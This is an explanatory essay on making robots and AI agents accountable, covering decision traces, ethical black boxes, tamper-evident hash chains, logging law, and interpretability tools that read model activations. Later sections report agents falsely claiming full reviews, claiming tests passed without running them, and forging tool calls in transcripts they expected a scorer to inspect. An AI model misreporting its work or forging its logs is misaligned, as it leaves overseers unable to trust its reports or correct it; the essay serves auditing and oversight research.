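| 1 | 10:41:08 | Person detected in doorway | None | None |
| 2 | 10:41:08 | Robot stops | Person detected in doorway | 1 |
| 3 | 10:42:08 | Errand times out | Robot stops (60 seconds earlier) | 2 |
| 4 | 10:42:09 | Robot heads home | Errand times out | 3 |

If the owner asks why the robot came home, software can follow the pointers from row 4 back to row 1. The care-home system goes back only one step, to keep its answers simple. With the same limit, the coffee robot would say that it came home because the errand timed out, which is true but not very helpful.

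The conditions come from the program that controls the robot, so "cause" here means precisely that the program checks these conditions and acts if they are true. The list of conditions is empty for detections because their causes lie outside the program, in the room and in the sensors.

When someone asks a question, a classifier identifies the type of event and the asker's likely role, such as resident, relative or technician. A dictionary turns the matching row into a plain sentence, and the language model Llama then rewrites it for that person. The classifier learned from 500 questions, half of them collected from real users while an earlier robot worked in a retirement home in Málaga. Experts and 30 participants rated explanations highest when Llama was given the cause, the role and the original question.

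### Why this plan and not another

Unlike either kind of log, a decision trace records the options the robot rejected, such as the coffee robot's detour through the dining room, and the reasons it rejected them.

If the robot also saves its state when it makes a decision, an investigator can rerun the decision with one thing changed. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, describe an older system called Debrief that stored an agent's internal state throughout a mission and afterwards varied parts of that state to find out which had been critical to a decision. For the coffee robot, the investigator could restore the state just before the errand timed out, change the dining-room door from shut to open and run the planner again. If the new plan went through the dining room, the shut door affected the original decision.

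Planners can answer "why A and not B?" in a similar way. A plan π is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, and its cost is the sum of theirs:

*c*(π) = *c*(*a*₁) + … + *c*(*a*ₙ).

To explain why it preferred A over B, the system restores the state from which it planned, adds a constraint that forces B into the plan, plans again and compares the costs of the two plans. Suppose a robot fetches coffee through the hall, and its owner asks why it did not go through the dining room. The robot plans again from the same starting state, this time with the dining room required, and compares the costs of the two routes in seconds.

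| | Through the hall (chosen) | Through the dining room (forced) |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the kitchen | 25 | 30 |
| Open the dining-room door | 0 | 20 |
| Fill the cup | 30 | 30 |
| Return through the hall | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 80 | 105 |

The robot can answer that the dining-room plan would have taken 25 seconds longer. Opening the door accounts for 20 of those seconds, but the shut door does not explain why the robot chose the hall. With the door already open, the dining-room plan would have taken 85 seconds, still five more than the hall plan. To find out whether the door mattered, the system has to compare the two plans again with the door open.

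Sometimes no plan satisfies the constraint, and the answer is that B was impossible. The plan that follows the owner's suggestion can also turn out better than the original, because many planners stop at the first workable plan they find. Even when B is worse, a comparison made afterwards does not establish that the robot made the same comparison at the time. The robot may never have considered the dining room, in which case it could truthfully say that the dining room would have taken longer, but would be confabulating if it said it rejected the dining room for that reason. The original trace can settle this if it lists the options that the planner examined.

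Cao and colleagues also object that an answer of this type shows only that a plan was the best according to the planner's own model, not that the model fits the world. To address this, they write a small program to check each assumption that the robot's decision-making relies on, then train a model to predict success from the results. In their demonstration, a simulated robot arranges blocks on a table. At one point it reports that its probability of success is about 0.05, and that it would have been 0.75 if an assumption about gripping the blocks had not been violated. This is useful to an operator, but the 0.75 figure comes from changing an input to a predictor trained on just 47 trials, not from running the robot again with blocks that were easier to grip.

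### Reading an answer off a behaviour tree

Some robots choose their actions with a behaviour tree instead of searching for a plan. Engineers write the tree in advance. It breaks a task into smaller ones and controls the order in which the robot attempts them. A *sequence* node runs its branches in order and fails as soon as one of them fails. A *fallback* node tries its branches in order until one succeeds. A tree for the coffee errand might be:

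- Fetch coffee (sequence)
  - Reach the kitchen (fallback)
    - Go through the hall door, if nobody is in the way
    - Go through the dining-room door, if it is open
  - Fill the cup
  - Return to the owner

On the morning with the coat, the hall branch failed because the detector reported a person, and the dining-room branch failed because the door was shut. The fallback had no branches left, so "reach the kitchen" failed, and "fetch coffee" failed with it. The explanation follows this path from the top down, so the robot first says, "I couldn't fetch the coffee because I couldn't reach the kitchen." If the owner asks for more, it adds that someone was in the hall doorway and the dining-room door was shut. For a question about purpose, such as "Why are you driving down the hall?", the software goes up the tree instead and answers, "To reach the kitchen, so that I can fetch your coffee."

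This works only if the levels of the tree mean something to a user, but engineers can arrange a behaviour tree however they like. Han, Giger and colleagues (2021) therefore sort its parts into goals, subgoals, steps and actions, so that the robot can give a short answer and save the details for follow-up questions.

A behaviour tree often contains less about preferences than a planner's trace does. If the owner asks why the robot tried the hall first, the tree shows only that the hall comes first in the list. It doesn't record whether the engineer chose that order because of distance, carpets or the dog.

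### Finding the step that a question is about

When people ask a robot about its plan, they rarely name the step they mean. For example, "Why did you come back with nothing?" shares no words with a step called "drive to owner". *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (2026) measures how well different methods find the right steps. Its system attaches several kinds of record to each step, including navigation feedback and heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced a neural network's output. A language model then selects the steps relevant to a question and combines their records into one explanation.

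The test used 180 questions about six plans. The score was F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of the selected steps that are relevant, with recall *R*, the share of the relevant steps that the method selects:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Language model | 0.91 |
| Embeddings, which compare texts by similarity of meaning | 0.62 |
| Rules based on syntax and keywords | 0.02 |

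The keyword method was close to useless, so its score is a poor measure of how hard the task is. The gap between the language model and the embeddings is more meaningful, since many log-reading systems use embeddings to select the steps they give to their language model. If the embeddings retrieve the wrong steps, the model will explain the wrong event, even if it reads those steps accurately.

In a preliminary study with 30 people, users preferred the combined explanations to raw logs and to explanations from the planner alone. This preference is evidence that the explanations are plausible, and the F1 score measures only the choice of steps, so neither result shows that the final text accurately reflects the records.

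### Where the explanations fail

A missing log record does not prove that an event didn't happen. CHECK, one of the CoBots' query operations, returns true if the log contains a matching record and false otherwise. Suppose the coffee robot had the same operation and its owner asked, "Did you pass anyone in the hall?" CHECK would return false if the hall had been empty, but also if the detector had been off or its messages had not been saved. The robot should answer "My log contains no record of anyone" unless it can also show that the detector was running. REFLECT has similar gaps. Its captions describe objects and their positions, so Liu and colleagues find it less effective for failures of low-level control, such as a badly timed gripper movement.

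More logging helps, so Scheltinga and Pek add their own messages to the standard ROS ones. But developers have to decide in advance what to record, and failures often involve something they did not expect.

The early rule-based ROS explainer prints "I have changed the planned path because there was an obstacle" when the distance to the goal has increased beyond a threshold and an obstacle is nearby. These conditions don't show that the obstacle caused the change. If the robot took a longer route because a door further on was closed, and happened to be passing a chair, the explainer would wrongly attribute the change to the chair.

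Software can avoid some of these mistakes by linking two actions only when the first produces something that the second requires. For example, a robot must have a cup in hand before it can fill it, so picking up the cup is linked to filling it. But this rule can miss the real reason for an action. *Building a Self-Explanatory Social Robot on the Basis of an Explanation-Oriented Runtime* (2025) discusses a robot that passes too close to a person and apologises. The robot didn't need to apologise to reach its destination, so tracing requirements back from the destination leaves the apology out. The paper adopts a distinction between *enablers*, which make a later action possible, and *demanders*, which make it necessary. Passing too close was the demander of the apology. In the coffee case, the charged battery was an enabler of the drive home and the timeout was its demander. Both came before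 the drive, so their order in the log doesn't show which was the enabler and which was the demander.

A language model can add details that the log lacks when it words an answer. Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) measured this for simulated marine vehicles in *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*. They trained three language models to answer questions from a vehicle's recorded state, such as its speed, heading and active behaviour. For "why" questions, the best model, Mistral, scored 0.978 for what they call semantic accuracy and 0.884 for semantic precision.

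Precision, the lower number, is the more informative one. It is the share of references to the vehicle's state that match the record, whereas accuracy also counts every ordinary word as correct. If an explanation has 40 words, eight of which refer to the vehicle's state, and one of those eight is wrong, its accuracy is 39/40, or 0.975, but its precision is 7/8, or 0.875. Mistral's precision means that roughly one reference in nine did not match the recorded state. Some mismatches may be harmless, because the measure compares words with a fixed vocabulary, but others could matter a great deal to an operator who can't see the vessel.

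A template can't make this kind of error because it copies its values directly from the record. It can still contain a false phrase, as the rule about obstacles does, and it can be very tedious. In *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) started with narratives that a program assembled from a formal store of knowledge about a robot's plans. The most detailed narratives would take an average of 12 minutes to read aloud, which a language model cut to 55 seconds.

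Whether the meaning survived was checked by computing the similarity between the short and long versions, which stayed above 0.7 on a scale where 1 is identical. This check is weak because it can miss a reversed meaning. If the long version contained "plan A was faster" and the short one contained "plan B was faster", the two texts would still be very similar. Cutting 93 per cent of the text also removes most of the detail, and the similarity score does not show whether the reason for the choice remains.

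User preferences do not settle the choice between templates and language models either. Gavriilidis and colleagues had 21 people choose between the two kinds of explanation without telling them which was which, but the participants judged clarity and informativeness, not accuracy.

### When a trace is faithful by construction

A decision trace is faithful by construction when it records the procedure that chose the action. The coffee robot's planner tests whether the dining-room door is open, finds it shut, rejects the detour and records each step as it goes. The care-home robot's causal log has the same advantage because its conditions come from the behaviour trees that control the robot. The rule about obstacles lacks this advantage because the navigation software chose the path and the explainer only observed it.

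The guarantee applies only to an unaltered trace, not to a sentence that a language model later generates from it. It also applies only to choices that the recorded procedure made. Many robots have a separate safety system that can stop the wheels regardless of the planner's output. If that system stopped the coffee robot, the trace would still accurately record the planner's decision, even though that decision had no effect.

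The most serious limit comes from learned perception. A symbolic planner reasons with statements that are true or false, but a detector produces scores, so the software has to convert the scores into such statements. *A Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sridharan and Meadows, 2019) describes a robot that plans with logical rules and carries out each action with probabilistic methods. When the outcome of an action is highly probable, the robot records it as certain. This makes the logic manageable but removes the doubt from the record. If a plan depends on five such facts, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the trace would present all five as certain, even though the chance that they are all right is about 59 per cent (0.9⁵).

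In the coffee case, the robot reduced the score of 0.90 to "person in doorway". If it had also saved the score, it could have told its owner that the detector was not certain. But neither the score nor the label explains the detection. The coat affected the score through a long series of multiplications and additions inside the network. The robot could record all of them, which would give a perfectly faithful trace of how the detector reached its output. But that trace would consist of millions of numbers, with no rejected options or stated reasons for the owner to read.

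## Records against which outsiders can check a report

The company that makes a robot usually decides what the robot logs, and often keeps the copies. If the robot hurts someone, the company has an interest in the outcome, so its summary of the log is unlikely to satisfy an injured person, an insurer or a court. They need a record that contains enough to test the company's account and that the company can't secretly change.

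### A flight recorder for robots

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) propose an equivalent for robots that work among people. They call it an ethical black box because they think leaving it out would be unethical. For Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, the box would store samples of images and sound, motor commands, actual joint positions, speech, battery level, network connection, location and its software's main decisions. Storing both commands and positions helps an investigator tell whether the robot raised its arm or somebody pushed it up.

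Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft open standard, which anyone may use free of charge. The box contains

- one "meta data" record, which identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person;
- one "data data" record, which gives the number of entries and the dates of the oldest and newest;
- many "robot data" records, which hold the sensor readings, movements, commands and decisions.

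Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box can't affect the robot's behaviour. The draft suggests saving motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten seconds. At that rate the coffee robot would write 36 entries a minute, and its minute at the kitchen doorway would leave about six pictures of the coat. Once the box is full, each new entry overwrites the oldest. A box with room for 10,000 entries would keep the pictures for just over four and a half hours. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's recorder may keep only 30 seconds.

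Every entry records the date and time, with a separate field for the robot's own clock in case the two disagree. Somebody still has to check that the times make sense. In the draft's sample log, a "Run" command has the same time as an earlier "Halt" command, 08:40:27.1, although it appears between entries from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. This is probably a copying mistake, but in a real log an investigator would have to work out when the robot received permission to move.

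The draft also has a field for a decision and the reason for it. A sample entry records that a wheeled robot turned left, with the reason "obstacle detected". However, this field is optional, as are those for images, motors and sensors. A robot could therefore fully comply with the draft and record nothing that would help explain an accident.

Winfield and colleagues also want robots to use the box to answer "Why did you just do that?" They concede in a footnote that this breaks the one-way rule, because the robot's control system would have to read from the box. A separate program that worked from a copy of the records could avoid this.

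### Staged accidents

A record is useful only if investigators can work with it. The RoboTIPS project tested whether they can by staging accidents and asking volunteers to investigate them. In July 2022, five volunteers acted out an accident with a Pepper care robot in Bristol. An expert in accidents and an expert in robot safety inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the log, and correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. In June 2023, a second team investigated a fictional case in which a girl had become distressed by changes in her robot dog, and traced the dog's behaviour to a software virus.

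A third exercise, in February 2024, better shows what investigators can establish from a log. Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged two incidents in a mock warehouse, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024). In the first, "Paul", who wore a powered exoskeleton on his arms, argued with his supervisor, "Mike", who fell and hurt his back. In the second, Paul had gone back to work alone when a box fell on his face. The black box recorded 12 values a second, covering the muscle sensors, the commands to the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. The two investigators hadn't seen the staged events and knew only what type of robot was involved.

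Mike said that Paul had used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, and Paul denied it. The log showed no arm movement at the time of the scuffle, which supported Paul. But a fault had stopped the box from recording the muscle sensors that day, so the investigators could not be confident that Paul was telling the truth.

After the second accident, Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding, but his manager suspected he had been too upset to control it properly. The log showed every value dropping to zero at the moment of the accident. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, which was correct, since the organisers had planned to disconnect it.

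Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss. That is too strong because, as they point out later in the paper, a fault in the black box could also produce a row of zeros. They recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing only that the robot is powered up and working. This log had no heartbeat, so the conclusion depended partly on Paul's testimony, which matched the log.

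The investigators found the data hard to understand and asked for a tool to plot or replay it. They also wished they had read the log before the interviews so they could have asked more pointed questions, although they worried that a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened. These exercises show that a log can help, but they don't measure how much, because no second team investigated the same accidents without one.

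To identify causes, Winfield and colleagues recommend why-because analysis, in which investigators ask of each suspected cause whether the outcome would have happened without it. They illustrate it with a fictional woman, Rose, who falls at home while her care robot fails to raise the alarm. Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but the bracelet was designed to send its signal through the home's wireless hub, and the log showed that the robot had lost its connection to the hub. The alarm would therefore have failed even if she had been wearing the bracelet. The investigators needed both the log and a description of how the alarm system worked to reach this conclusion.

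### How a hash chain exposes later edits

An investigator also needs to know whether anybody has changed the log since the accident. The draft standard for the black box ends each entry with a checksum, a short code computed from the entry's contents. If a storage fault garbles the entry, the code will almost certainly no longer match. The checksum doesn't protect against deliberate changes, because a person who edits an entry can compute a new checksum for it.

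A hash chain does offer some protection. A cryptographic hash function *H* turns a text of any length into a short value, in such a way that nobody has a practical method of finding two texts with the same value. In a chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i* and ‖ means that the two texts are joined together. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the coffee robot's log would work like this:

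1. The robot writes "10:41:08 person ahead" and computes its hash, 7c1e.
2. It writes "10:42:08 errand timed out", joins this text to 7c1e and computes the next hash, b052.
3. It writes "10:42:09 heading home", joins this text to b052 and computes 49da.
4. It sends 49da to somebody the manufacturer does not control, such as the owner's insurer.

Suppose the manufacturer later changes the first entry to "10:41:08 door closed" to hide the detector's mistake. The insurer asks for the log and recomputes the hashes.

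| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7c1e | e90b |
| 2 | b052 | 1f73 |
| 3 | 49da | 5ac8 |

The last hash should be 49da, so the insurer knows the log has changed. Deleting an entry or swapping two would also change that hash. The insurer does not need to see any pictures of the owner's home until there is a dispute, because the hash reveals almost nothing about what the log contains.

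The fourth step is essential because if the only copy of 49da were on the manufacturer's computers, the manufacturer could edit the first entry, recompute all three hashes and present a consistent chain. In *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents*, Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024) address this by storing proofs of a robot's recorded messages on a public blockchain, a chain of hashed records that many independent computers hold. They warn that in a closed blockchain, authorised members could change a block and recalculate the later ones.

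If a black box overwrites old entries in a hash chain, it has to keep the hash of the last entry it discarded. Once the first entry is gone, for example, nobody can check the second without the first entry's hash, 7c1e. The chain also protects entries only after a hash covering them has left the robot. If the robot sends a hash every hour, somebody with access to the robot has up to an hour to change the latest entries undetected.

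A hash chain does not show that the entries were true or complete when the robot wrote them. The entry "person ahead" was false from the start, and the chain would preserve it unchanged. If the software never recorded that the dining-room door was shut, the chain would still pass every check.

### Who has to keep such records

Standards and laws differ considerably in how much they require. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft of IEEE 7001, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE. It sets separate levels for five groups of people, including users and accident investigators. For robots, the levels for these two groups are roughly as follows:

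| Level | Accident investigators | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot | A manual |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs | An interactive manual or simulation |
| 3 | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions | A "Why did you just do that?" function |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | A "What would you do if …?" function |
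| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | Not defined |

A system complies if it reaches Level 1 for just one group, so a robot with a manual and no log could qualify. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a system complies, and want manufacturers to state its level for every group. An assessor checks only whether each feature is present. The standard does not require every robot to reach the highest level. In a worked example, a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner logs its decisions but not the reasons for them, because it has only a few behaviours and does not learn.

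The EU's AI Act is legally binding, unlike IEEE 7001, which is voluntary. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. None of these articles specifies a hash chain or any other method of detecting edits to the logs.

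The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). A coffee robot would need such a log only if it counted as high-risk.

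Cars come under separate vehicle laws. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help, requires a dedicated data store that records when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or is involved in a detected collision. Each entry has a date and time, and the store must be protected against manipulation, including deletion. After a crash, these records can help establish whether the driver or the system was in control. They do not include the detector's reading of each camera image, so outsiders could not use them to explain why a car had braked for a coat.

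### Agents' reports compared with their tool logs

Software agents built on language models are easier to check in one respect, because they act by calling tools, for example to open a file or run a test, and the program around the model can record every call. When an agent reports what it did, researchers can test the report against this log. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that the surrounding program records from information that the agent declares about itself, which includes such reports, and regard the agent's declarations as the weakest kind.

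Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues did this for 12 models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026). They gave each model five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting mathematical proofs. The files all fitted within the models' input limits, the tools all worked, and the instructions asked the model to report how it had scoped its review. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

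A program searched the tools' output for lines that occurred in only one file. A file counted as touched if at least one such line had reached the agent. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. The table gives the results for six of the models and for all 12 together, as percentages of all runs.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
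|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| All 12 models | 32.1 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 35.9 |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of runs. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4 per cent were misleading, either because the agent claimed to have read everything or because it did not mention the gap. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually did not mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 always described its coverage, but when that coverage was incomplete, the description was wrong more often than not.

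Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but their users at least knew the review was unfinished.

In a further 1,200 runs with six models, requiring agents to delegate work to other agents increased the number of files they covered. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share of misleading reports rose for the Claude models and did not fall significantly for the GPT models.

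The rates should not be applied to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues refined the jobs by repeatedly testing them on Claude Opus, and chose large sets of files partly because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The models also have successors now. Still, each false claim contradicts a record of what that agent had opened, and the lenient definition of "touched" favours the agents.

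### Plans, actions and reports in everyday use

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (September 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions of real work in which developers used programming agents, mostly Claude Code. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls. On average, the final report referred to only 9.4 per cent of the actions in the log. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, its average F1 score was 0.20.

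The 9.4 per cent figure largely reflects how short the reports are, and few developers would want to read about every action. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims, each of which could match at most one action. Even a completely honest report of that length could refer to no more than 7 per cent of the log.

The comparison with the agents' plans is more interesting. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted every planned, executed and reported step into six types, such as read, write and execute. They then measured how much of the report's sequence *R* also appeared, in the same order, in the plan *P* and in the log *L*:

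repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|.

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that occurs in both, possibly with other steps in between, and |*R*| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports doing all three. The report matches the plan completely (3/3) and the log only partly (2/3), so its repair score is 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

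Across the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report, the median score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled that plan (rank correlation 0.55). Some of this correlation could come from how the measures are built, because a log with few types of action tends to match both the plan and the report poorly, which raises both measures. The result held when the researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but this does not fully remove the concern.

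Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false, but their method failed. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules could not settle. A person checked 99 of these judgements and accepted only 36 per cent of the claims, while the model had accepted 67 per cent. Agreement between them was only slightly better than chance (κ = 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers therefore draw no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3 per cent of claims were unsupported. This failure matters to anyone who plans to have a language model check reports against logs, particularly because most of the errors favoured the agent.

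One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only text searches of the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared server, but it had never run the command to do so. A reader can catch both errors by checking the log for the action each claim depends on.

### When the record itself misleads

Such checks depend on knowing what each entry proves. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) examines a platform that used a coordinating agent's own announcements of repairs to the shared software as its audit trail. Lei and Lei looked for ten announced repairs in the code and report that four failed the check. These four failures are weak evidence for their conclusion that the announcements are unreliable. In two cases the relevant code was in a different file, in one it was in a directory they had not searched, and in the last they could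 not reproduce their own negative result. Lei and Lei also run the platform, so an independent check would be stronger evidence.

Sometimes a report comes from the program running an agent rather than from the agent itself. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of 58 failed runs by a team of agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding program had then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The dataset's human annotators mostly attributed these failures to some other agent. Logging which component produced each message would make this mistake much easier to avoid.

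Wang and colleagues find two larger gaps. None of the 25 entries in their benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain, from the evidence an agent found, through its tool calls and stored memories, to its final answer and any later repairs. The published descriptions of the recording systems they reviewed also do not mention signatures or any other way to reveal edits. Without such protection, whoever runs an agent could cut, reorder or rewrite its log unnoticed, which matters much more to an outside auditor than to a developer looking for a bug. The survey began from 15 chosen works and followed their citations, so it may have missed some systems that do better.

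Signing a complete log would protect it better, but doing so takes substantial resources and can expose private material. Deleting that material to protect users may remove what an auditor needs. The survey suggests committing only to the log's structure, meaning its entries, links and order, which could reveal deletions without disclosing the contents.

The agent may also interfere with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of forged tool calls. A hash chain would not expose a forgery that an agent wrote before the hash was computed. The recorder therefore has to take its data directly from the tools and run somewhere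 the agent cannot write.

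## Explanations read from a language model's activations

A tool log can show that an agent never opened a file it claims to have reviewed, but it can't show what the agent's model computed while writing that claim, because that information exists only in the activations.

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of numbers (about 4,000 in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B). People can't read these lists directly, so researchers have tried to translate them into words, at first one concept at a time and more recently in whole sentences.

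### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Each direction *d*ᵢ is a feature, and *f*ᵢ is its strength. At any one token, nearly all features have zero strength. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of about 131,000 features for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher or another language model labels a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strong. A feature that is strong on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" would probably get the label "city names".

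If the coffee robot used a language model as its planner, a feature labelled "blocked path" might be strongly active when the robot gave up the errand. However, such an explanation is only a list of labels. It can't include an idea that has no feature in the dictionary, and each label is a guess based on examples.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations in ordinary language. In the design Anthropic describes, the oracle usually starts as a copy of the target, the model under study. Researchers then fine-tune it (train it further) to accept activations as input.

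1. The target reads a text, and researchers save its activations at some of the tokens.
2. The oracle receives a prompt that contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as "What is the secret word?" At each placeholder, software adds a saved activation to the oracle's own.
3. The oracle writes an answer without seeing the target's text.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, give the formula for the second step. If *r* is the oracle's activation at the placeholder and *h* is the target's, *r* becomes

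*r* + ‖*r*‖ · *h* / ‖*h*‖,

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. The target therefore contributes a direction, which the software rescales to a size that the oracle can handle.

The oracle is trained on about a million questions with known answers. Some are about what a hidden instruction told the target to do, some are yes-or-no questions about the text, and others ask for the words just before or after the activation. In the usual test, researchers fine-tune a target to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it, then ask the oracle for the word. Anthropic's oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tests for hidden knowledge or behaviour, even though they had learned only from the target before it acquired the secret. On the fourth, where ordinary prompting could get the target to reveal its secret, the oracle was not the best method.

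Anthropic warns that an oracle might be "too expressive". If the target's activations encode several clues that a user is Irish but not the conclusion itself, an oracle could infer the conclusion and wrongly attribute it to the target. A sparse autoencoder is less likely to do this because it does so little computation of its own.

### Models trained to describe themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues asked whether a model can explain its own internals better than another model can, an advantage they call privileged access. They fine-tuned several models to produce the existing label of a Llama-3.1-8B feature when given the feature's direction, and tested each model on 1,550 new features. A language model graded from 0 to 100 how closely each description matched the existing label, and agreed with human graders about 81 per cent of the time.

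| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B's features | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version trained as an assistant | 77.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same series | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with its activations aligned to the target's beforehand | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, from a different developer | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without the alignment | 63.9 |
| Label of the most similar feature in the training set | 58.5 |
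| Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning | 40.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B beat Qwen3-8B by six points, but two of Llama's close relatives did just as well. The advantage therefore seems to come from having activations similar to the target's, which other models can also have. Alignment helped the 70B model for the same reason. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect, adding 36 points. The gap between Llama and Qwen was wider for whole activations (about 50 to 21, on a different score) than for single features.

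The experiment also involves self-explanation only in a loose sense, as Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. A fine-tuned copy of the model describes the frozen original, and researchers choose the direction it describes. The experiment does not show that a model in an ordinary conversation can inspect its own activations when a user asks why it gave an answer.

Two further tests come closer to explaining causes because their correct answers are found by intervention. In activation patching, researchers save an activation while the target processes "Rome is the capital of", insert it while the target processes "Paris is the capital of", and check whether the answer changes from France to Italy. In input ablation, they remove a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question. The explainer must predict whether the answer will change, and to what. Here the target was Qwen3-8B.

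| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Patching: exactly right (%) | Hint removal: exactly right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of the hint cases, although the answer changed in about half of them. This agrees with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models without special training predict their own behaviour poorly. Fine-tuning clearly helps, but success at hint removal need not involve introspection. The fine-tuned copy still has almost the same weights as the target, so it can partly work out the target's answer by processing the question in much the same way.

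### Natural language autoencoders

All these explainers learn from answers that researchers already have. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns from the activations themselves, after a short introduction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two language models, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbalizer *V* turns an activation *h* into a few short paragraphs of text, *z*. The reconstructor *R* reads only that text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average squared error,

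*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖², with *z* = *V*(*h*).

Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the mean activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time, and 1 is perfect.

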